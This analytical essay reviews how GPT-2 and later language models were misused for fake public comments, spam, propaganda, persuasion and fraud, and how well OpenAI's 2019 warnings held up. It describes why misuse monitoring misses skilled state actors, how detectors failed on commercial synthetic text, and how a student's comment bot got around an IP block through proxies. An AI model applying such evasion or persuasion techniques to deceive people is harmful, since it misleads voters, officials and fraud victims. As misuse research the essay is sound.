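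The tests also didn't compare GPT-2 with a person doing the same job quickly without it, which is the comparison that matters most for judging added harm. Kreps and McCain kept three texts out of 20, so they had to read about seven for each one they used. If checking a text takes two minutes, a usable article takes about 13 minutes. GPT-2 would then save a lot of time for a propagandist who would otherwise spend an hour writing an article, but it would slow down one who copies a real article and changes the names in five minutes, as Delip Rao had said fake news producers often do. To find out which case was typical, researchers could have given two groups of people the same pay and deadline, one with GPT-2 and one without, and counted the credible articles each produced.

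GPT-2's main advantage over copying existing text was variety. Eric Zelikman had pointed out that variety matters for fake comments but much less for fake news, yet most of the 2019 experiments were about news. Solaiman and colleagues mention one exception, a study in which Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that convinced human readers. They used the smallest version, which OpenAI had published on the first day.

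## What GPT-2 was misused for after its release, and why so little was seen

Researchers could test what GPT-2 was able to write, but their experiments couldn't establish whether anyone was using it to deceive people outside the laboratory. OpenAI monitored for misuse from February to November 2019 and saw very little. Nobody seems to have documented a serious case since. Either few people misused GPT-2 or most who did went unnoticed, and there is some evidence for each explanation.

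### How OpenAI looked

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. They also talked to security experts and to policymakers in defense and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues describe three tiers of people the staff were looking for.

People in the lowest tier have little skill or money and may act out of ideology or curiosity, but they can still cause trouble. Twitter users once fed offensive phrases to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, until it produced offensive tweets of its own and Microsoft withdrew it. People in the middle tier can program well enough to build something harmful, such as a tool for web spam. The top tier consists of advanced persistent threats, security researchers' term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims that often work for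 a state.

OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but the talk had declined by the time it released the second version in May. Most of it seems to have been a reaction to the press coverage, and the people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. OpenAI saw no clear case of anyone sharing malicious code, and no large-scale misuse. It found "a small number of cases of explicit public plans for misuse", but no sign that anyone had the means to carry them out. By November it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but still no code.

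This kind of search works well for finding the lower two tiers, who often plan in public, but is much less likely to find a government. Solaiman and colleagues admit that the top tier's actions are "notoriously difficult to monitor and mitigate", and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting such groups. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI acknowledged in its November announcement that "we cannot be aware of all threats".

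### What an empty search is worth

Finding nothing is good evidence of absence only if the search would probably have found something. Suppose that the chance that a certain group is misusing GPT-2 is $p$, and that a search would notice the misuse with probability $d$. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

$$p'=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 30 percent. If the group consists of amateurs who boast on forums, $d$ might be 80 percent, and an empty search lowers the chance to about 8 percent. If the group is an intelligence agency, $d$ might be 5 percent, and the chance falls only to 29 percent. These numbers are invented, but by OpenAI's own account $d$ was far lower for states than for amateurs. Its search was therefore fairly reassuring about amateurs but gave almost no information about states.

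The search for misuse also ended just as the full model came out. In 2019, OpenAI saw how people behaved when they could download only the smaller versions or another group's copy.

### A thousand comments on Medicaid

The best-documented attempt to deceive people with GPT-2 came in the last days of OpenAI's search for misuse. Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020) reports that Max Weiss, a 21-year-old student, was studying how advocacy groups influence legislation when he realized how easily a bot could flood the websites where US agencies collect public comments. Agencies must consider relevant comments before they decide, and Weiss wanted them to see this weakness.

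Weiss chose a proposal from Idaho to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* explains each step. He fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 other states, after replacing the names of states, cities and governors with Idaho's. The model then generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant. Some were written as if by invented people, including a social worker with more than 35 years' experience in Idaho.

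A bot submitted the comments between 26 and 30 October 2019, waiting a random time after each. They made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments the agency received. After 897 had arrived from one internet address at Weiss's university, the site began blocking that address. The bot sent the remaining 104 through 20 other addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt without further obstacles.

Weiss then tested whether people could tell the fakes from the other comments. He recruited online workers and excluded those who failed to sort six easy examples, which left 108. Each read 20 comments from a random selection of 50 by GPT-2 and 50 by other commenters. They classified 49.63 percent of the comments correctly, about the same as chance.

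| Who wrote the comment | Readers answered "human" | Readers answered "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 69% | 31% |
| Other commenters | 67% | 33% |

Weiss's summary gives 49.63 percent as the share of fake comments that readers classified correctly, but that figure covers both fake and human comments. Readers recognized only 31 percent of the fakes because they took most comments for human. They did so about equally often with both kinds, which means they couldn't tell them apart. Weiss had made the task harder by choosing the best half of the output and keeping the comments short. Some of the human comments also read like machine output, apparently because people had copied them from a form, and one still contained the words "[Insert Comment Here]".

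On 4 November, the first working day after the comment period, Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments. He had tagged each one so that officials could find it. The next day OpenAI announced that it had seen no instances of misuse. It had presumably not heard about the Idaho comments.

This demonstration did little harm beyond making some extra work for officials. But a lobbyist who did the same thing and kept quiet would probably have gotten away with it, for less than $100 by Weiss's estimate. It is unclear what the lobbyist would have gained, because agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments rather than count the comments, and GPT-2 mostly repeated arguments that people had already made in other states. The invented personal experiences are more worrying, because an official might take them as evidence.

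### Bots, spam sites and propaganda

People also used GPT-2 to run Twitter bots. *TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2020) collected tweets from 23 bots that imitated real people, ten of which used GPT-2. Those ten wrote 29 percent of the bot tweets in the collection, and most of the rest came from older and simpler programs. Fagni and colleagues wrote that there was "still no misuse episode" involving such text. However, they had looked for accounts that mentioned automatic text generation in their profiles or linked to their code. Anyone using a bot to deceive people would have been very unlikely to disclose it, so this search could find parodies but would almost certainly miss impostors.

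Search spam is the most plausible case of real misuse. For *Deepfake Text Detection* (2022), Pu, Sarwar and colleagues bought articles between November 2020 and April 2021 from services aimed at people trying to raise web pages in search rankings. One service, Kafkai, said it fine-tuned OpenAI's models, including GPT-2, and charged the researchers $129 for 1,000 articles. Another, ArticleForge, said it used GPT-2 and two other models, and charged $57 for a month of unlimited articles. The researchers could not verify either service's claim about its models.

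If the claims were true, people were selling GPT-2's text for 13 cents an article or less. Such services need customers, so some of the text probably ended up on the web. But Pu and colleagues bought their samples directly from the sellers, so their work shows that the text was for sale but doesn't show that it misled anybody. The harm from an individual spam page, such as wasting a minute of a reader's time or pushing an honest site down a place in the search rankings, is also small and hard to measure.

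Bahri, Metzler and colleagues at Google did a much larger survey of the web for *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020), running OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on 500 million English pages. The pages it flagged most strongly included text that seemed to have been machine-translated into another language and back, sites selling essays to students, strings of search keywords, and hidden pornographic nonsense. The share of low-quality pages jumped at the start of 2019, and the researchers suggested that better text generators might be the reason.

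GPT-2 is unlikely to have caused that jump, since even its smallest version was not public until the middle of February. The detector also flags bad writing whatever its origin. Its scores matched human ratings of language quality more closely than those of a program trained to recognize spam, so Bahri and colleagues proposed it as a test of quality. The survey can't show how many pages GPT-2 generated, but it does show that spammers had other ways to fill the web with nonsense.

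Researchers produced the known fake reviews and the best-known propaganda to see whether they would work. Google Cloud's *Attention is All They Need* describes how the security company FireEye fine-tuned GPT-2 on tweets from Russia's Internet Research Agency to make the model's rather formal prose look like social media posts, with hashtags and erratic punctuation. Tully and Foster (2020) presented similar demonstrations with text, images and audio in *Repurposing Neural Networks to Generate Synthetic Media for Information Operations* at a security conference in August 2020.

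A real Russian operation came to light a month later, when Facebook removed 13 accounts and two pages that it attributed to people linked to the Internet Research Agency. *IRA Again* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) reported that the network mainly promoted a website that claimed to be an independent news outlet. The operators used AI to make the faces on their fake profiles, according to WISH-TV's *After FBI tip, Facebook says it uncovered Russian meddling in US election*. Nobody seems to have traced the site's articles to GPT-2, or publicly traced any other influence operation to it.

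### Why text was seldom what abusers lacked

The fake comments on net neutrality in 2017, two years before GPT-2, are some of the best evidence for Delip Rao's view that fake news producers were not short of writing. The regulator received 22 million comments, and Weiss cites an analysis that attributed 17 million of them to twenty campaigns of near-identical comments.

The method was to write a sentence with gaps and fill each gap from a short list of equivalent phrases. A sentence with eight gaps and three choices for each has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ versions. GPT-2 would have made the campaigns harder to expose, as Eric Zelikman had argued, but it was not needed to run them.

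The Russian network of 2020 had attracted little engagement by the time Facebook closed it, and better prose would not have given it readers. Its operators used AI to make their accounts look real, which was apparently a more pressing problem for them than the writing.

If abusers usually lack accounts and audiences, GPT-2 should have been most useful to those who needed neither. Public comment forms fit this description best, because anyone can submit text and officials have to consider it. Search spam nearly fits, because the search engine supplies the readers. The evidence that GPT-2 was used is also strongest in these two cases, which makes this explanation more convincing than the others.

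### Whether the work of using GPT-2 put people off

Someone had to weed out GPT-2's bad output, and Weiss's experiment gives an idea of how long this took. People in his survey spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. At that speed, reading 2,082 comments would take just under eight hours, or 28 seconds for each of the 1,001 he kept, which is too little work to deter a lobbyist.

The checking would deter a spammer who wanted a million messages, because at the same rate it would take about 7,800 hours. The spammer could instead write one good message by hand and send it a million times. The forum users OpenAI observed were mostly interested in bulk operations like this. Such operations earn very little per message, so GPT-2's unreliability mattered most for them. Weiss thought a program could weed out bad messages by checking spelling and requiring certain keywords, but he did not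 try it.

People on the forums did have technical difficulty using GPT-2, but the difficulty was not great. Weiss used an old laptop and a free online notebook that another programmer had published for fine-tuning GPT-2. He thought a novice could write the program to submit the comments in under a dozen lines. Jack Clark's later explanation, that abuse had to wait for simple interfaces, fits 2019 better than the following years. By November 2020, a Kafkai customer only had to choose a category and paste in some opening text. This was close to the public service that OpenAI had expected someone to build, but no visible wave of abuse followed.

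### What platforms checked, and what they missed

Large platforms, like the spam filters Rao had described, look at more than wording. Solaiman and colleagues observed that, in their public statements, Twitter, Facebook, Google and Microsoft all emphasized other signals, such as internet addresses, the timing of messages and the connections between accounts. OpenAI found this somewhat reassuring.

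Protection depended on each site's own defenses. Medicaid.gov accepted 897 comments from one IP address before blocking it, and Weiss got around the block with ordinary proxies. Facebook found the Russian network because of a tip from the FBI, not because of anything odd in its prose.

These defenses may also have made GPT-2's misuse harder to count. A platform that deletes a network of accounts because they share an address has no particular reason to check whether a language model wrote their posts, so some GPT-2 spam may never have been recorded as such.

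Poor detectors could have hidden more. Pu and colleagues tried six on the text they had collected, scoring them by a measure called F1:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of synthetic articles a detector catches, $FN$ the number it misses, and $FP$ the number of human articles it wrongly flags. One detector, which used GPT-2's own word probabilities, scored 98.5 percent on GPT-2 text that the researchers had generated themselves. On a mixture of 1,000 Kafkai articles and 1,000 human ones it scored 1 percent, so it caught at most about ten of the Kafkai articles. Anyone who had checked a Kafkai customer's website with this detector would have concluded that people wrote it. Two detectors that used RoBERTa did better, scoring 87 and 89 percent on news articles from ArticleForge.

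So hidden misuse is quite possible, and the number of known cases is a poor guide to how many people used GPT-2 to pad a website or write a few dozen reviews, but a better guide to large campaigns. These need many accounts and people to run them, and investigators can discover them without recognizing any of the text as synthetic, as they did with a Russian network of only 13 accounts. Large-scale GPT-2 propaganda would probably have left some trace by now, though a small operation by a careful government might not have.

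## Whether the misuse came with later models

OpenAI's February 2019 warning was about large language models in general, so the lack of much known misuse of GPT-2 doesn't show whether the warning was wrong or only early. People have used later models for all four misuses OpenAI named: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. Much of the propaganda that investigators have exposed drew little attention, and what did spread relied heavily on older methods, such as getting real news outlets to print a false story. It is harder to say how much harm fraudsters have done with language models.

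### What people did with GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting developers and researchers use GPT-3 on its servers, without releasing the weights. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Truth, Lies and Automation*, which describes how the model performed on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. CSET found that GPT-3 was best at writing many short, varied messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little human help. It could expand a headline into a story with the right slant, but did so consistently only after fine-tuning. In a small test it rewrote news articles from a new point of view reasonably well. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but the researchers couldn't tell how believers would respond.

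The other two jobs needed a person to steer the model and choose among its outputs. Together, they could write messages aimed at a particular racial or religious group within minutes. They could also change opinions. The share of people who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five of the selected messages. Kreps and colleagues had found no such effect when they tested GPT-2's stories about immigration. The difference may be due to the better model, but it may also be due to the subject, since most Americans have probably thought less about sanctions on China than about immigration.

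CSET concluded that GPT-3 would help propagandists write far more but would not replace them. It recommended targeting the fake accounts that spread propaganda, because the text was too hard to tell from human writing. It also called its results a low-end estimate, since real attackers could have more money and fewer scruples.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups who were trying to misuse GPT-3, often for purposes it had not foreseen or had expected to be rare. OpenAI had designed its rules and monitoring to catch misuse such as misleading political content and malware, but what it found included spam for dubious medical products and users role-playing racist fantasies. Spam was on the 2019 list, so OpenAI had foreseen it but misjudged how common it would be.

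OpenAI had also expected long articles to be the main danger, because earlier propagandists had written them by hand. It therefore limited how much text GPT-3 would produce at a time, but a trial showed that these limits made little difference to how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which can draw attention to a misleading story, might be the greater risk.

Hundreds of cases in less than two years is far more than anyone has found for GPT-2, but OpenAI could also see much more of how GPT-3 was used, because every request went through its servers. The increase is probably due both to GPT-3 being a better model and to OpenAI seeing more of the misuse, and it's impossible to tell from the count how much each contributed.

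### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

None of the 2019 tests compared propagandists who used a language model with those who didn't. A Russian operation later made a similar comparison possible because it switched to AI partway through.

DC Weekly posed as an American news site, with invented journalists and a ready-made professional design. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 22,889 articles from the site, published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied stories word for word, largely from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit, and changed little except the name of the source. In 2019, Delip Rao had described this way of making fake news. The operators then began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories, mainly from Fox News and Russian state media. They sometimes left pieces of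 the model's replies in the published text, including a note that GPT-3 had generated the article.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues left the two months before the switch out of this comparison because output had fallen sharply then, and including them would have exaggerated the increase.

GPT-3 probably helped the operators by giving them more stories to use rather than by saving time, since copying and pasting was already very quick. They had relied on a few sites that already had the slant they wanted, and those sites published a limited number of stories. The leaked fragments show that with GPT-3 they could start from an ordinary news report and ask for a version that was cynical about NATO or favorable to Donald Trump. They also had AI score stories for importance, apparently to help choose which to use.

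The researchers also tried to measure whether the site covered a wider range of topics. They had a program estimate the share $p_i$ of each article that belonged to each of 28 topics, and then calculated the article's entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is zero if an article covers one topic and rises as the article mixes in more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or about 55 percent (the paper calls this "almost twice"). But this average measures how mixed each article is, not how much the articles differ from one another. A site with 28 articles on 28 separate topics would score zero. The wider choice of sources is better evidence that the coverage broadened.

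Wack and colleagues tested whether the new articles were more persuasive by showing 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible with either set. The operators therefore gained more articles and original wording with little or no loss of persuasiveness.

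The researchers could not rule out that the operators also changed other things in September 2023. The study also measured how many articles DC Weekly published, but not how many people read them. Tens of thousands of people on social media repeated the site's false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts, and so did members of the US Congress. But that story was one of a dozen or so carefully crafted inventions, and the rewritten news seems to have served mainly to make the site look real. GPT-3 therefore contributed to the story's success, though it may not have written it.

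### How persuasive synthetic text became

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3's articles with propaganda from several sources. They found that GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive and, with human editing, could sometimes match the originals. VICE's headline, *AI-Generated Propaganda Is Just as Persuasive as the Real Thing*, leaves out both the "sometimes" and the human editing.

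In the largest experiment, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to argue for a chosen position (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 points more than a 200-word message from the same model did, an advantage of 41 percent, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. About 40 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

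In 2019 OpenAI had worried about text that people would simply read, such as articles and posts, and had listed more capable dialogue programs among the benefits. If these experiments are a good guide, the most persuasive use of language models grew out of dialogue programs.

The models persuaded people mainly by making many claims that sounded factual. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. Yet when they told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than one point.

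In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, whom they paid to prepare. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. The advantage came from the speed and length of its replies. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

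All of this is far beyond what GPT-2 could do, but the participants had agreed to argue with a stranger and most were paid for it, whereas a propagandist has to find people who will do that without pay.

### Persuasion outside the survey

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views while they used it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and 3,160 Americans used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest had an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation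 in which a chatbot openly argued with them about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open argument moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, hidden persuasion shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size, and the open argument shifted it by 21 points.

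Velez and colleagues attribute this mostly to a lack of chances for the chatbot to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with the persuasive version had heard anything about it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even then, 40 percent never heard about it.

Lack of openings can't fully explain the gap. If the 40 percent who heard nothing didn't change their minds, the average effect on the rest was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is only a sixth of the effect of the open argument, so a remark in passing must also persuade much less than a direct conversation. Timing also explains part of the gap, because the researchers measured the open argument's effect immediately and the hidden persuasion's effect over weeks. If the open argument faded as GPT-4o's conversations did in the British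 experiment, its effect after a month would be about 0.14 standard deviations, four times the hidden effect instead of ten.

The experiment is about a company that slants its own chatbot, not a foreign agent with fake accounts, but both need people to encounter the argument. If a share $r$ of voters does so and each is $s$ points more likely to change sides as a result, the overall vote shifts by

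$$\Delta = r \times s$$

With $s$ at 21 points, a campaign that draws 1 percent of voters into an open argument gains 0.2 points, and one that draws in 20 percent gains about 4. For most elections 21 is surely too high, because the researchers chose basic income partly because few people had fixed opinions about it. A much better model raises $s$ but does little for $r$. Ben Nimmo, who had investigated the Russian network of 2020 and now did similar work at OpenAI, said much the same in 2024 about five influence operations that the company had disrupted. LAist reported that he thought AI helped them write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

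Opponents can also make a model less persuasive by telling people it is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a survey experiment with 2,144 people in which a short message saying ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party made it 28 percent less persuasive.

### The midterm elections of 2026

American voters seem to have used chatbots for politics mainly to look things up, and not very often. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), a summary of a researchers' meeting held days before the midterms, cited a Pew survey in which 8 percent of adults had used a chatbot for election information. People asked for facts, such as the date of the vote, much more often than they asked whom to vote for. Most answers about how, when and where to vote were right 92 to 95 percent of the time. The remaining errors could mislead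 many voters without anyone intending it.

Political campaigns are trying to use chatbots to start conversations with voters, who don't start them on their own. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warned that these chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. Such conversations are closer to the open argument that worked so well in experiments, although a voter can ignore a campaign's text message, while a paid participant has good reason to keep replying.

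Campaigns also spent heavily on AI-made advertisements. Franz and Ridout (2026) found in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that many of the ads did not disclose that they used AI. After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (faked images or video), won a Senate seat in Texas.

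Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, so his victory doesn't prove that they had no effect. To measure their effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and didn't see them. The ads also relied mostly on pictures and sound, whereas OpenAI's 2019 warning was about text. So there is no sign from the midterms that AI deceived voters on a scale that mattered, but they are a weak test of the forecast.

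Safeguards remained uneven. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on tests by the Brennan Center, a voting rights nonprofit, in which popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. But most of the chatbots tested could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves.

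### What spread from the Russian and Iranian campaigns

In October 2026 OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of two influence operations, which Antoniuk (2026) describes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, for the news site The Record. The Russian operation set up a fake research center in Latin America and recruited local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for and seem to have written much of what the center published. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

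Faking documents was a minor part of the work, however. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write memos telling their bosses how well they were doing. In one memo they said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish report on it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country. The memos may be unreliable, because OpenAI found that the operators also took credit for events they had not caused.

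The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and used their names to offer articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized publications. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

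In 2019 OpenAI had worried about deceptive text "at scale", but nearly 100 articles in 15 months is six or seven a month, which one busy freelancer could write. The Iranians gained good English. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who also worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that AI helped them write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have struggled to do a few years earlier.

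OpenAI found that campaigns built on placing stories in established outlets reached more people than those built on fake accounts. This finding fits its original worry about misleading articles better than its 2022 suggestion that short posts might be the greater danger. It is also consistent with Nimmo's view, because an established outlet already has readers. But the two operations are a small sample, and a figure such as 2 million followers does not measure how many people read an article or believed it.

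Other campaigns of 2026 did less well or are harder to judge. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" by a Chinese network that attacked the building of American data centers. In August it banned Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community (OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that some researchers complained they had been listed as affiliated when they were not. If so, the institute was using real people's names, which is closer to the impersonation OpenAI had predicted than inventing a journalist is.

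OpenAI said that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. The company has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells the tool. But the details support it, because people still recruited the staff, invented the stories and found the outlets.

### Scams, spam and text written for money

Fraudsters need only a few people to reply, not a public audience. By February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft had found governments using their AI tools to write text for phishing, according to VICE. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware.

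Ordinary criminals also use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a "pig butchering" scam, in which criminals gain a victim's trust over time before taking their money. The scammers often targeted American men in their forties with medical jobs, and approached them by replying to their Facebook posts about golf. In this and other scams, the criminals used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and sound less obviously foreign.

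Much like the Iranian operators, the scammers gained the ability to write good English. The critics' point that spam filters look at more than wording applies well to mass email, but less well to a personal reply about golf, which has to convince a person after it gets past the filter. Case studies like these can't show what share of all phishing uses AI-written text, or how many victims would have kept their money if the scammers' English had been worse.

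Text written for profit, which Jack Clark came to see as probably the most disruptive use of language models, also grew into more elaborate businesses. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026), published by Semafor in September, described a new kind of video business that used AI to write political scripts and hired actors to perform them. The nearly identical, sensational videos attacked Democrats and reached millions of viewers. The AI-written script was the cheap part, and the actor made it look like one person's sincere opinion. These videos don't clearly fit anything on OpenAI's 2019 list. They are faked in a sense, but the aim was to make money, and viewers who agreed with them may not have felt deceived even if they had known that AI wrote the scripts.

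### Whether the fears are still overblown

The best evidence that people still overestimate the danger comes from Velez and colleagues, who conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. The propaganda cases support the same conclusion. More than seven years after OpenAI's warning, models can out-argue champion debaters, yet batches of AI-written comments still get few replies. If fluent text that is easy to produce were enough to sway the public, there should be clearer signs of it by now.

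The opposing argument is that investigators see only a small part of the misuse, and usually the careless part. The operators of DC Weekly, for example, published pieces of the model's replies. The Russians in Latin America wrote internal memos on an American company's servers, and Linvill thought this had helped OpenAI catch them. A developer can observe only its own models, and users can switch to another developer's. OpenAI connected an operation it had disrupted to one that Anthropic had exposed, but only because Anthropic had published its findings. Software that detects synthetic text can't reliably find the misuse that investigators miss, because it still makes many errors on short posts.

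People who run their own model are even harder to find. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model whose weights anyone can download and had a second model pick its most persuasive replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, at least matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who did this on their own machine would not appear in a developer's report.

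These are strong reasons to think that the number of known cases is too low, but weaker reasons to think that hidden propaganda has had large effects, because a lie has to reach many voters to change many votes. Tens of thousands of people saw and repeated the story about the yachts before the public knew who was behind it. Investigators are more likely to notice a popular lie than to identify its author.

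Fraud is different, because its victims are scattered and each sees only their own case. Suppose a scammer sends a million messages, and better English raises the number of victims from ten to fifteen. If each loses $10,000, the model has added $50,000 of harm, and no outsider would notice the five extra victims. A thousand such scammers would add $50 million. These numbers are invented, but they show that the total harm can be large even when no single case attracts attention. Anyone who calls the fear of AI-written fraud overblown therefore needs evidence about losses, because a lack of prominent cases doesn't show that losses are small.

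The damage to public trust is also diffuse. According to Bode and Groome, surveys found that American election officials worried AI-generated content would undermine confidence in elections. But these surveys measured officials' concern rather than actual loss of trust, which has many other possible causes.

From the evidence so far, the fear that cheap synthetic text would sway large numbers of people still looks exaggerated, while the fear that it would make fraud more effective looks better founded, though the scale of that fraud is uncertain.

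### The 2019 forecast, item by item

Each of the four misuses has appeared, so OpenAI was right about the kinds of abuse. Users were writing spam with GPT-3 within about three years of the warning, while the first clear case of a state-backed news site came after four and a half. The dates in the table may be late, because no AI laboratory published regular reports on such cases until OpenAI began doing so in early 2024 (OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025)). Before then, a campaign could have gone unreported even if a developer had noticed it. In the impersonation case, from OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025), the senders of messages claimed to be employees of three organizations concerned with geopolitics.

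| Misuse predicted in 2019 | Seen with GPT-2 | Early documented case with a later model | Known scale in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Only in experiments | DC Weekly, using GPT-3 from September 2023 | Nearly 100 articles by seven invented journalists in about a dozen outlets. Effect on readers' opinions not measured |
| Impersonation | Twitter bots that openly imitated real people | Messages posing as staff of three organizations, reported in June 2025 | Individual cases, such as the false education authority in Peru. No count of people deceived |
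| Abusive or faked social media posts | Bots, but no known campaign | Influence operations that OpenAI reported in 2024 | Batches of Iranian comments with few likes or replies. Harm from abusive posts not measured in these cases |
| Spam and phishing | Probably search spam; talk of phishing, but no known case | Spam for medical products with GPT-3, reported in March 2022; phishing text for governments, reported in February 2024 | Several documented scams. The cases give no total for messages, victims or losses |

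## What the delay achieved and what it cost

Most of the known misuse of language models came years after OpenAI published the full GPT-2, so the delay can't have prevented it. Any benefit must have come during 2019 or from the delay's influence on how developers released later models. OpenAI held the full model back for almost nine months, but anyone could download a close copy after about six.

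### The copies of 2019

By 20 August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size copy. OpenAI found these conversations difficult because they involved "talking candidly about proprietary systems". Companies often keep such systems private for commercial reasons, so the lack of a published copy is only weak evidence that these groups shared OpenAI's worries.

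Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had trained a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. According to his technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), the work took him about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. Google supplied the computing power, the expensive part, for free. Leahy planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

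Leahy withheld very little by keeping his model private. In *Addendum*, he reported that its perplexity on LAMBADA was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2 and 99 for the best model before GPT-2. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February. But he thought that its faults were easy to fix, and that someone could save a lot of computing by starting from his weights.

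Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did much better in late August. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, and they published the weights. Google again provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. They wanted to show that OpenAI's strategy could not work, because if two students with no language modeling experience could copy GPT-2, many other people could too.

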